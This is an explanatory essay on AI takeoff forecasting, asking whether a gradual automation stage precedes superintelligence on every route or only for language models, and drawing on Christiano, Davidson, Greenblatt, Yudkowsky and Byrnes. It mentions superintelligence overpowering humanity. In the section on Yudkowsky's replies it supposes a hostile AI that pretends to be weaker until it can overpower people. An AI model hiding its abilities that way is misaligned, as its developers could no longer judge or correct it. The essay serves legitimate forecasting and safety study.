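# Is a gradual automation stage part of every route to superintelligence, or only of language models?

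## What the automation stage is, and what the question asks

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the transition from AI that is about as useful as a human to superintelligence, which is AI that reasons much better and faster than people in nearly every field. The automation stage begins when AI does a noticeable share of human intellectual work, including AI research, and ends when AI does all of it. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, have been moving through such a stage for several years, taking over parts of programming, writing and research one at a time. Some forecasters expect the same gradual automation on any path to superintelligence that developers could realistically follow. Others attribute it to how developers train language models and expect a later method to skip it.

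Much of the planning for advanced AI depends on the automation stage happening. Tom Davidson, who modelled the subject at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists in his *Takeoff speeds report* what a longer run-up would provide: clear evidence of danger before the point of no return, time for safety work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and time for the technology to spread beyond one developer. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, notes that when someone finds a way to talk a language model out of its restrictions, the developer can fix the fault in the next version, but that a fast enough takeoff may leave no next version to fix. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the broader worry that hard decisions would have to be made much faster than human institutions can make them.

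If the stage is general, every route to superintelligence gives people some warning and some time to adapt. If it occurs only with language models, they may automate office work for years while a different method remains in obscure papers. That method may then go from toy demonstrations to superintelligence with very little public warning. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects roughly this, and concludes that people must do the safety work for the new method while it still looks irrelevant.

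### The methods

A route here means a method of building highly capable AI, together with the steps real developers would take to get there. For a language model, developers first train a neural network to predict human text and then train it further on tasks and feedback. They do this by gradient descent, a procedure that makes many small changes to the network's numbers, each slightly reducing its error.

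Gradient descent needs a measure of error, and two sources of it recur in the dispute, imitation learning and reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, the system learns to produce what people produced in the same situation, such as the next word of a human document. In reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards for outcomes, such as a point for winning a game. Language models are trained with both, starting with imitation on a vast scale. A system that learns "from scratch" gets no human examples. The standard example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that started from random play and learned by playing against itself. Byrnes's candidate for the method after language models is what he calls brain-like AGI, a future AI that learns by the same principles as the human brain. He thinks AlphaZero is a better analogy for it than language models are.

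### Two measures of a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects a gradual transition, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should precede the first two-year doubling.) Even a slow takeoff in this sense would make for a very unusual decade. Davidson restates the test as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. By his calculations, world output went through four doublings between 1100 and 1913, each two to three times as fast as the one before, and no doubling since 1913 has reached a ratio of 2.

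Davidson prefers to measure takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks AI could automate, rather than by output. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), published by Open Philanthropy, he measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of these tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. The percentages refer to tasks, not jobs as people often paraphrase them, and each task is weighted by the share of all pay that people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that the engineering would be profitable and would take an organisation under a year if it made the work a priority. "Automate" means that enough computing power exists to run a copy for every worker the AI would replace. He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but 5% could reflect one isolated success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% the world might already have changed beyond recognition.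 His median estimate is about three years, assuming that developers reach 100% by scaling up and improving current methods.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), which gave the debate much of its vocabulary, Nick Bostrom timed the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* gives his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Christiano and Davidson mostly time the automation stage, which comes earlier. Because these periods differ, one forecaster can call three years "slow" while another finds the word absurd.

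### Gradual, slow and visible

"Gradual" describes a progress curve without discontinuities. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the extrapolation of its past, and measures its size by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. "Slow" refers to how long progress takes, so a gradual curve can still go from bottom to top in months. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away.

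Writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Davidson expected both no break in the trend of AI progress and less than a year between AI that matches expert AI researchers and AI that could easily overpower humanity. Training a large model takes far more chips than running it, so a developer that had just trained an expert-level system could run it as tens of millions of researchers, compared with the hundreds of people it had employed before. Progress would become extremely quick but stay continuous.

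The effect on economic output is a separate question, because regulation and slow adoption can hold output down for years after the capability exists. Limited physical capital can hold it down for longer. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stay fixed. He treats economic figures as lagging indicators, which may change only after dangerous capabilities have arrived.

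The output test also has a purely arithmetical problem, which the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raised and Christiano discussed in reply. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and let human output be 1. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from 1/81 to 1 and the total from 1.01 to 2, just short of a doubling before counting ordinary growth in human output. A yearly tripling is therefore almost exactly at Christiano's boundary between slow and fast takeoff. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only 1/8, and in the four years before it the total has risen by about 12% plus ordinary growth. Takeoff is then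 fast by the output test, even though AI output grew smoothly.

Christiano accepted much of this. He raised his odds of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but added that nearly all of that probability was in scenarios close to the boundary. He also pointed out that humans and AI produce more together than the sum of what they produce separately, which would slow takeoff. He had become less sure of his measure but remained about as sure of the gradual transition it was meant to capture. Economic output is weak evidence for or against an automation stage, and the lack of faster economic growth does not show that AI has stopped improving.

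An automation stage requires a span of calendar time in which an unfinished system does useful work, so it is not exactly the same as any of these properties. A method could improve gradually for a decade at levels too low to be useful, then cross the whole useful range in one training run, and there would be no stage. Byrnes allows that a single run might pass both "clearly relevant" and superintelligent within the same week. Conversely, a few sharp jumps two years apart, each letting AI take over another fifth of human intellectual work, would count as an automation stage.

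### Three claims under one question

People who ask whether every route has the stage may have any of these in mind:

- *Conceivable routes:* every possible way of reaching superintelligence passes through it.
- *Realistic routes:* every way that actual developers would take passes through it.
- *Language models only:* the stage comes from language models, and other methods lack it.

The claim that every conceivable route includes a gradual automation stage is the easiest to refute, because one coherent counterexample is enough, even if it is unlikely. Bostrom described one in which developers find a single missing insight after everything else an AI needs is already in place. He also thought the routes differed greatly. Genetic enhancement has to wait for children to grow up, whereas improving a software copy of a human brain might get easier once the first copy worked. Even Christiano,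 who thinks a sudden leap past the intermediate levels is improbable, puts its probability at under 10% rather than ruling it out.

If the claim covers only realistic routes, it depends on budgets, competitors and existing chips. A researcher might in principle find a finished algorithm on a desktop computer, but the discovery would not be sudden if well-funded laboratories had already spent years running clumsier versions on enormous clusters. Most of the dispute is over this narrower claim, and evidence about how technologies usually develop and what developers do with half-working ones is relevant to it.

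The claim that only language models go through a gradual automation stage is stronger than Byrnes needs, because his prediction is about brain-like AGI. If developers reach superintelligence that way and skip the stage, it would make no practical difference that several untried methods would have had long ones. One likely exception is enough to refute the claim that every realistic route includes the stage, but it doesn't show that language models are unique.

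The question here is whether the method that reaches superintelligence goes through an automation stage itself, since the world could go through one with a different method. Suppose language models come to do half of all AI research, and then another method goes from obscurity to superintelligence in a month, with no automation stage of its own. Byrnes expects a milder version of this, in which cheap language models are used everywhere as research tools. People would then have years of practice with AI, but little of it with the kind that overtakes them.

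### What in a language model might produce the stage

"Language model trained by gradient descent" bundles several features together, and a successor could keep some and drop others.

Small training steps are the feature most successors would share, since developers train nearly all current neural networks, including AlphaZero, by gradient descent. They are also the least convincing cause of a gradual automation stage. Small steps may make ability rise gradually within a training run, but they don't determine how long the run takes or whether anybody uses the half-trained system. Byrnes remarks that one man with an abacus could in principle take aeons to finish a single run. The calendar pace must depend on something else, such as hardware speed or the developers' caution.

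Imitation of human text is a better candidate for explaining the automation stage. The network learns many useful human skills early on, because people have already written the letters and programs that it learns to produce. According to Byrnes, imitation also limits the network to roughly what people already know. A system with both this early skill and this limit would be useful long before it could replace anyone, which roughly describes the automation stage. A system that learns from scratch has neither.

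Another possible source of the automation stage is language models' need for large amounts of computing power and data. Training is expensive, so developers have to raise money, which gives them a reason to sell each intermediate version. The expense also makes progress depend on how fast developers can obtain chips and improve their algorithms. Forecasters combine computing power and algorithms in a measure called effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the stage comes from this need for resources, a method that needs little compute could lack the stage, whatever it learns from. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like learner would need about one consumer gaming chip, even for training.

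### Bostrom's relation

Bostrom offered a simple way to sort these views:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard each given gain in intelligence is to achieve. The rate of progress is the first divided by the second, so if effort triples while each further gain becomes twice as hard, progress runs one and a half times as fast. Nobody can compute a takeoff from this relation, because intelligence has no agreed unit and the reading-group guide describes the relation as true by definition. It is useful for distinguishing two ways a takeoff could be fast, which are high optimisation power and low recalcitrance.

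According to Byrnes, forecasters who expect language models to reach superintelligence, such as the *AI 2027* team, assume that recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving AI) is high and rising, but that optimisation power (the effort applied to improving it) rises even faster as AI takes over AI research. Their fast takeoff therefore depends on an automation stage. Byrnes expects a new method to lower recalcitrance. Once that method does anything impressive, he thinks, recalcitrance will be low all the way to superintelligence, so takeoff would be sharp even without extra effort.

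Christiano, who holds that worse versions of a technology come first and are already worth using, would expect a new method to change recalcitrance much less. People who predict a sudden drop in recalcitrance usually point to an overhang, a stock of unused resources, such as chips or unread text, that a new method can use at once. One participant in the reading group asked why a human-level AI that could read very fast would not have already read most of the internet when it was less intelligent. If developers take each easy gain as soon as it becomes available, few are left to arrive together at the end. Davidson's approach to the disagreement is to estimate how much more effective compute it takes to get from an AI that can do a fifth of the tasks to one that can do them all, and how quickly developers could add that compute.

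## The view that any realisable route passes through it

The best-known case for a general automation stage is older than useful language models. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued from how people develop valuable technologies of any kind, and his reasoning did not depend on predicting text. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applied similar reasoning to Byrnes's brain-like AGI. He is unsure whether superintelligence will come from language models, and he expects a gradual transition either way.

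### Christiano's argument from worse versions

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because it is easier to build. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. As a rough example, he thought that AI too weak to double world output in a year might still raise it by 50% in a year, and that this weaker AI would probably arrive years before the stronger one.

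Competition makes it hard for a developer to skip the intermediate versions, because another company can profit by selling them first. Christiano argued that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth it for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that merely transformed the world. That developer would have made enormous profits for six months.

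Christiano agreed with a reader who restated the argument in terms of trade-offs. Developers want AI to be as useful as possible, but they have to give up some of one property to get more of another, such as speed for generality. The best available combinations improve gradually, so a new system is unlikely to be far better than everything before it. Christiano gives the same answer to people who think AI will become general all at once. If generality is so valuable, designers will accept a slow or expensive system to get it early, and the first general systems will be weaker than people. In 2018 he suspected that researchers could already have built an AI that would eventually learn anything, but hadn't because it would have been far too slow.

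Other forecasters expect a single missing insight to separate weak AI from powerful AI. Christiano replied that this pattern is uncommon in the history of technology, and that AI applications up to then had depended relatively little on key insights. He also doubted that output would leap when developers removed the last humans from a process, because he expected that by then the humans would be adding only a little to what the machines could do alone.

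He treated self-improvement the same way, expecting AI that is mediocre at improving AI before AI that is great at it. He put numbers on this in a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects an abrupt takeoff. Christiano said that at some point AI will make AI research as a whole twice as fast. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the first doubling took a year, the series 12 + 6 + 3 + … would add up to 24 months, so people would have only about a year left after the first doubling, even though the curve is smooth.

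Christiano said he would expect a sudden takeoff if people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its ability, and one day became willing or able to. The gains they had put off could then arrive together.

### Greenblatt's version for a new method

Byrnes's scenario looks like a hard case for this argument, because the method he has in mind is one that hardly anyone is selling early versions of. Greenblatt's reply can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

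1. A weaker version of any new method comes before the complete one. People building brain-like AGI, for example, would have a crude form of the brain's learning procedure before they had the most efficient form.
2. The method first becomes useful on very large computers, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.
3. Making the method efficient takes time. An early version might need a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at some specific tasks.
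4. The method takes a reasonable amount of time to pass through the range of human ability.
5. So it automates large parts of AI research before it reaches superintelligence.

The conclusion depends on the claim about the human range. A crude method on an enormous cluster could go straight past human level if its ability rose steeply enough with computing power. Developers would then have an inefficient superintelligence, and shrinking it to fit on a gaming chip would come too late to provide an automation stage. Greenblatt supports the claim mainly with the history of game-playing programs.

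Byrnes accepts that, in technology generally, a weaker version comes first. But he says that until its developers had nearly finished, the weaker version would do nothing impressive that existing techniques cannot do. The two men therefore disagree about how useful the early versions are and how long they last.

Greenblatt acknowledges that support for his expectation that large computers come first is mixed. One general reason for it is that a developer with a crude algorithm and a huge budget can often get a result before anyone finds an elegant algorithm that needs less computation. Christiano made the same point in 2021, saying that for almost any task, computers at first need a lot of computation and later need less. But Greenblatt also relies on the history of machine learning, where larger training runs repeatedly came before more efficient ones. He adds that the order depends on whether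 scaling up is easier than improving the algorithm. The order would be reversed if a research group happened to find the efficient algorithm first.

Experience with language models matters most for the claim that efficiency takes time. Byrnes thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, which researchers could complete quickly once they understood it. Greenblatt answers that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developing it still took many years of research. A thousandfold gap in efficiency would last three years if efficiency improved tenfold a year, but if a team closed the gap in a month, there would be no time for a gradual automation stage. While the gap remains, developers can make up for it only with more chips. They could get some quickly by taking over the data centres that now train language models, but would then have to wait for factories to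 make more.

Greenblatt expects the transition to last from six months to a few years, depending on when one starts counting, with some chance that it takes about a decade. He says this estimate depends little on language models themselves reaching full automation. However, it is partly based on the pace of progress he has seen in language models and expects to see again, so a method that progressed at a very different pace would weaken his case even if all the general claims about technology held.

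### What the probabilities cover

Greenblatt has put numbers on several related events, each with conditions that people tend to drop when they repeat them.

| Event | Condition or period | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A small team with less computing power than 32 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger and better-resourced group has created powerful AI | Other groups are not deliberately holding back for a sustained period | About 3% |
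| A sudden advance causes a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress, or perhaps 400 times the effective compute | Before AI can fully automate AI research | About 10% |
| The same jump | At any point before extremely capable superintelligence | About 20% |
| Language models, including ones trained further by reinforcement learning, are the main method by which AI comes to automate AI research fully | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, arrives before 2035 | About 65% |

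None of these figures is the probability that the automation stage will be missing. The 3% covers only cases that use few people and chips and also finish within two weeks. It excludes a large laboratory that did the same thing in a week, and a small team that took two months. Greenblatt describes the figure as his view before giving weight to people who disagree, and would go slightly higher after doing so.

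The jump of two years' progress would shorten an automation stage but would not necessarily remove it. A factor of 400 over two years is a factor of 20 a year, so a stage that would take three years at that pace would still have a year left after the jump. Greenblatt also finds it plausible but unlikely that a tenfold increase in effective compute will eventually produce four to six times as much improvement as it does now. In that case, AI could pass through the human range in months, or perhaps weeks, without any single discovery causing it.

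The 65% estimate is about which method automates AI research, and the other 35% includes gradual methods as well as sudden ones. Greenblatt finds it hard to imagine moving the 65% estimate above 90% or below 30%. He thinks it much less likely, perhaps 30%, that developers will reach superintelligence basically by scaling language models.

The gap between those last two figures allows for a case in which language models automate AI research and the automated researchers then find a different method that has no automation stage of its own. Greenblatt's argument gives the least support to an automation stage in this case, because automated researchers could make a new method efficient much faster than human researchers could.

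Christiano is also less certain than his place in the debate suggests. Scott Alexander's 2022 summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reported that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three at the time. Christiano gave perhaps a 10% to 20% chance to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky describes. Both men defend a strong expectation, and neither claims to have shown that every realistic route must be gradual.

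### Yudkowsky's replies

Commenting on Christiano's essay before the two talked, Yudkowsky agreed that weaker systems come before stronger ones but said that this settles very little. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI might come a month before one that is great at it, or an hour before. Christiano's conclusion requires a gap of years, and the fact that worse versions come first doesn't show that the gap is that long.

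He also denied that a small shortfall in technology means a small shortfall in results. An AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability, and one with 95% of the ability need not have even a tenth of the effect. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 in one year leads only to a minor paper about a benchmark, but going from 66 to 200 in one year changes everything, even though a historian who knew the right measure could plot the whole rise as a smooth curve.

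Yudkowsky compared the threshold for self-improvement to the one in a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny difference in the design produces an enormous difference in the outcome. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 has shrunk to less than a twenty-thousandth of its original size, while one with a factor of 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold.

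The comparison is less damaging to Christiano once human researchers are part of the reaction. Let them produce one unit of progress a year, and suppose that every unit of progress lets AI contribute a further $k$ units. If these contributions come quickly, total progress per year is

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

for $k$ below 1. At $k = 0.5$ progress is twice as fast as with humans alone, and at $k = 0.9$ it is ten times as fast. The share of progress that comes from AI is equal to $k$ itself, so AI does a fifth of the work at $k = 0.2$ and approaches all of it as $k$ approaches 1. There is a sharp threshold at 1, but AI does a growing share of the research on the way there. Whether this amounts to an automation stage depends on how long developers take to raise $k$ from 0.2 to 1. Christiano expects years, on the grounds that if some system could improve itself explosively in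 a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and that earlier one would already have set off the takeoff. Yudkowsky thinks the whole climb could be very short. The chain-reaction model is compatible with either.

#### Which early products?

Yudkowsky complained that the gradual story leaves the intermediate AI unspecified. It would have to be general enough to transform the economy but not general enough to improve itself to superintelligence, and it would have to stay that way for years. He asked why nobody would build the complete version in the meantime. He also doubted that such a product could reach its customers. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes most of the time, and an AI that could drive cars would need permission before it could be used on the road.

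Christiano answered that some jurisdictions would allow AI to build factories, solar panels, robots and data centres, even if many did not. His better example was coding assistants, which he expected to start out poor and improve gradually until they sped up programming very significantly, well before superintelligence. Language models have since followed that path, which answers Yudkowsky's question for them but not for a method that nobody has built yet.

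The objection about regulation counts more against Christiano's output test than against an automation stage, because a laboratory doesn't need such permission to use its own AI in its own research. Alexander gives a more serious reason why the stage might not appear. Suppose an AI is hostile to people, has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and would need an IQ of 800 to overpower them. It would do best to pretend to be weaker for a year. Developers would then get useful work only up to the level it chose to show, so the last part of the stage would be missing even if its ability grew smoothly.

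#### Money in the wrong place

Christiano's argument assumes that developers invest in the right method early. Yudkowsky pointed out that this requires there to be no approach on which somebody might spend $1 billion before anyone else had spent $100 million. He thought important advances often come from areas where few people are investing, so companies could spend trillions on AI and still neglect the approach that produces the decisive prototype.

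Christiano agreed that progress can jump when a large laboratory takes over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He expected this to be rare at the front of a field where companies already spend heavily, because they have taken the easy gains. He also said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He allowed that a new method improving faster than the established one could produce a very large advance if people waited to adopt it until it was far better. He was betting that they would adopt it earlier, while it was still slightly worse than its predecessor.

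The most serious objection to applying his argument to Byrnes's scenario is that whether an early version is "worth using" depends on what else is available. When there is little useful AI, people will pay for even a crude new method. When cheap language models already write software and draft research, the new method must do much more before anyone prefers it, so less of its development happens after it becomes useful. Better language models could therefore shorten the automation stage of whatever replaces them. An investor who saw the new method's promise might still pay for a huge training run while it was worse than the competition, as Greenblatt expects, but would have to rely on a forecast, since there would be no profits yet.

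### What would refute it

The word "realisable" can make the view true by definition. If a method went straight from toy demonstrations to superintelligence, a defender could find some feeble predecessor and call it the weaker version. One reader of the debate imagined another excuse, that although AI was a crowded field, the winning method came from an uncrowded part of it, where the theory had never predicted gradual progress. The gradualist reply was to judge by the task instead of the method. If a method that few people were working on suddenly overtakes the best existing systems at something people care about, even something as broad as making money, that is surprising under the view. According to this reply, such surprises happen but account for a small share of technological progress.

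To make the claim testable, its holders have to define a realisable route by the budgets, chips, knowledge and competitors that developers actually have, without mentioning the stage, and say how long the weaker versions last. The claim would then be false if a method that well-funded developers were free to pursue reached superintelligence, and no earlier version of it had done a noticeable share of intellectual work for more than a few weeks. It would still be false if a toy version had solved puzzles a year earlier, or if a language model had helped to write the code.

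That observation would come too late to help anyone prepare, and Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding an earlier one. They discussed betting on Codex, OpenAI's early coding model. Christiano guessed that its value would start below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he should not be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. He said that 10% annual growth in world output, clearly caused by AI, would sound much more like Christiano's view coming true, though his own view did not rule it out. Christiano remarked that Yudkowsky could not win some of these bets until the world ended.

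Ordinary events could more easily count against Christiano's view. He said he would be surprised to see a research budget produce something worth far more than the budget, and thought that if the world could end out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should also appear out of nowhere. Another reader suggested that AI might take off when somebody finds an algorithm whose computing requirements grow much more slowly with the size of the problem. Christiano knew of no economically significant case, but said that one would make him at least more sympathetic to a fast takeoff, and that he would probably change his mind a lot if they were common.

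Greenblatt's version can be tested by the size of the computer on which a new method first does something that language models cannot. If that happened on a handful of chips, and no clumsier version had run on a large cluster during the year before, it would be strong evidence against his claim that large computers come first, even if the system fell well short of superintelligence.

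## The view that it belongs to language models

Byrnes agrees with Christiano that hugely profitable inventions rarely come from sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made years earlier. Several of the exceptions he lists in *Foom & Doom 1* are modest, such as wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. But he sees reason to expect another exception in AI, because the human brain runs a learning algorithm that lets people found companies and invent sciences, and nobody knows how it works.

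Byrnes works on AI safety at the Astera Institute and studies brains more than language models. He thinks language models automate work gradually because of where their abilities come from, and that a brain-like learner would get its abilities differently.

### The algorithm in the cortex

Byrnes describes the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He believes that it starts out more or less random and learns from there. The same kind of tissue comes to handle vision, language, movement and scientific reasoning. He thinks this learning algorithm, helped by a few structures deeper in the brain, is basically what makes people intelligent.

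Byrnes makes a similar argument about the whole brain for readers who doubt this about the cortex. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is rather small, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and us. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to survival on the savannah. So there is a fairly compact algorithm that can do all this, which Byrnes calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the cortex's six layers do, and the simulations that support some of them have no practical use. With a correct and complete theory, programmers could write software that learned to do whatever a cortex can.

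The brain is good evidence that such an algorithm exists, but even a short one can be very hard to find. One commenter on the essay noted that tightly compressed information looks like noise, so the genome's small size doesn't make it easy to read. Byrnes uses that size only to limit how complicated the algorithm can be, and doesn't expect anyone to find it by reading the genome. He adds that developers can ignore much of the brain's complexity, such as the circuits that control vomiting. His examples of simple ideas that took a long time to find include Judea Pearl's framework for causal inference, which ended decades of confusion. These examples make a long search for a simple idea plausible, but they don't show how much engineering comes after the idea.

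Other readers questioned whether language models lack the algorithm. One, who had built models of the basal ganglia (deep brain structures involved in choosing actions), thought the cortex and a language model do roughly the same thing, building a large predictive model of the world. He expected human-level AI to be a language model with some extra parts. Such a system would be useful from the start, because language models already are. Byrnes disagrees. He thinks language-model researchers already know about the brain's other tricks and have adopted the useful ones, so the missing part must be the cortex's own algorithm.

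### What language models do instead

Byrnes thinks developers make up for the missing algorithm with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering. To show the difference, he asks what it would take for AI to start doing a new kind of work, such as industrial design. Economists who see AI as an ordinary technology expect people to do the research needed to adapt it. People who expect language models to become generally intelligent think AIs will eventually do this research themselves. Byrnes expects that nobody will need to do it, just as nobody has to develop a new kind of brain before a person can learn industrial design.

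In the comments, he wrote that he would expect developers to prepare a language model to run a restaurant by collecting emails and files from many successful owners, or by building a simulated restaurant for it to practise in, which no human owner does. If every occupation needs its own data and training, developers will automate occupations one at a time, starting where data is plentiful or profits are largest. A system that learns each job for itself could spread to all of them at about the same time.

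Greenblatt agrees that the difference is real but doubts that it changes the speed of takeoff much. He expects that by the time AI can fully automate AI research, it will do some of this adapting for itself and some of the more human kind of learning. He also thinks people would benefit from building training data for themselves on hard tasks, especially if one person could learn something once and share it with many copies of themselves.

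Byrnes's explanation depends on language models getting most of their ability from human text. Developers now also train them heavily by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but Byrnes argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) that this training adds comparatively little. One study he has cited found that when a model solves a problem on its first try after reinforcement learning, the version from before that training could usually solve it at least once in a thousand tries. Choosing one answer out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, since $2^{10} = 1024$. He estimates that getting from a random network to that answer would take hundreds or thousands of bits.

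He also has an explanation for cases where reinforcement learning seems to create an entirely new ability. Suppose a solution takes 20 correct steps and the original model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in $10^{20}$ attempts, so nobody will ever see it succeed. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model solves the problem about 36% of the time, even though the original model could already do each step some of the time.

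This example also shows that counting information is a poor guide to ability, because a change that adds little information can turn a useless system into a useful one. A commenter similarly said that some bits matter far more than others, and noted that a reinforcement-learning program fits in about 500 lines of code. Byrnes acknowledges that the public studies are old by the standards of the field and did not use the best models. The evidence supports his claim that language models get most of their knowledge from people much more strongly than it supports the claim that people's knowledge limits what the models can do.

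### Why a crude version would look useless

Byrnes thinks people learn from each other very differently from how language models learn from text. A person who hears a phrase she doesn't understand is more likely to say "huh?" than to start repeating it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but he expects that a language model trained without any grammatical text would never produce grammar.

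A brain-like learner therefore has to reach human understanding without copying it. Byrnes believes anything that could stop it from reaching superintelligence would also stop it from using language and doing intellectual work that language models can't do. If so, developers will have removed nearly all the obstacles by the time the method first impresses anyone. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled human and very little more to take far beyond it.

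He considers a method relevant once many people see it as a path to human-level AI in the very near future, use it for intellectual work, or see it produce impressive results. Until then, he expects it to resemble probabilistic programming today, which has a few good benchmark results, some niche commercial uses and a small group of enthusiasts. An early version might make money in robotics without most people noticing.

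Byrnes said in the comments that he is "off the hook" while a new method is no better than language models, because his prediction covers only the research between surpassing them and reaching superintelligence. Some of the abruptness he predicts would therefore come from competition with language models. Without them, the same method might have spent years as a useful assistant.

In a podcast interview in early 2026, the host compared language models to aeroplanes and Byrnes's future method to a rocket. Byrnes replied that inventing a heat-resistant tile for a rocket doesn't help anyone build a better aeroplane. He worries that people dismiss research on new methods because it does nothing for language models. The analogy explains why a component might look useless, but complete rockets were useful as weapons long before one could reach orbit.

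### The estimates

Byrnes gives figures for most parts of this scenario and presents them as guesses, often with an "I dunno" attached.

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Research between the method's first impressive result and superintelligence | 0–30 person-years |
| Calendar time between the method seeming irrelevant and superintelligence | 0–2 years |
| Hardware needed to train human-level AI from scratch | About one consumer gaming chip |
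| Length of a training run, from a random start to adult human level | Perhaps a couple of weeks |
| Time until the method arrives, counted from 2025 | Probably 5–25 years |

Byrnes's highest figure, thirty person-years, is the work of 15 researchers over two years. He reads the *AI 2027* scenario as having millions of person-years of research between the same two points, at least 30,000 times as much. He bases his low estimate mainly on the simple core.

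Byrnes says he won't defend the hardware estimate in the essay, which rests on his opinions, set out elsewhere, about what the brain computes. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, because training on one gaming chip might take many months. The figures are at least roughly consistent. GPT-4's training took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and Byrnes expects the new method to need a thousand times less computation than language models did in 2022, or about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so ten of them would finish in around 23 days at full speed and somewhat longer at realistic speeds.

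Compressing 18 years of human learning into two weeks requires a speed-up of about 470 times. Byrnes assumes a speed-up of at least 100 times, from faster and more parallel computing and from cutting out time that human learning wastes. At 100 times, training would take about nine weeks, which is short enough that a single training run wouldn't make takeoff gradual. He also expects researchers to make the method efficient while it still looks irrelevant, because they won't want to wait a year for a result they could get sooner by spending a few months programming.

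If all this is right, developers may have little reason to release the method before it reaches superintelligence. Training would be so cheap that they wouldn't need early revenue to pay for chips. Their engineers could make easy improvements to the next version instead of preparing the current one for customers. Concerns about safety or the AI's welfare might also delay a release. Byrnes isn't sure that the developers would use it much themselves before superintelligence arrived.

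Several of these reasons depend on his guesses about how much compute and research the method will need. If training were expensive or improvements took years, developers would again face the usual pressure to sell early versions, and the expectation that nobody will deploy the method would be less likely to hold.

Byrnes allows that developers could choose to go slowly, but thinks this would gain them months at best. Going slowly would require one group to be far ahead of the others, keep excellent secrecy, and be willing to use its lead for testing. He also considers that he may be wrong about the speed, and that mediocre human-level AIs may spread around the world for five years before superintelligence. He expects that the superintelligence could still overpower all of them, so even a real automation stage would not remove the danger that worries him most.

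### Name the bottleneck

A follower of Christiano might object that Byrnes has the order wrong. Before an AI learns as well as a person, developers could already use greater speed, larger scale and copying to make up for its weak algorithm. They would then have a clumsy but useful system.

Byrnes replies that it is reasonable to expect developers to use any one ingredient early if it gives an easy and enormous gain, so that something else limits progress. But this can't be true of every ingredient, so Byrnes thinks people who expect a gradual transition should be able to say what the limit is. Byrnes can't see what would let the new method do impressive work that is clearly leading towards human-level AI, yet keep it short of superintelligence during hundreds of person-years of experiments.

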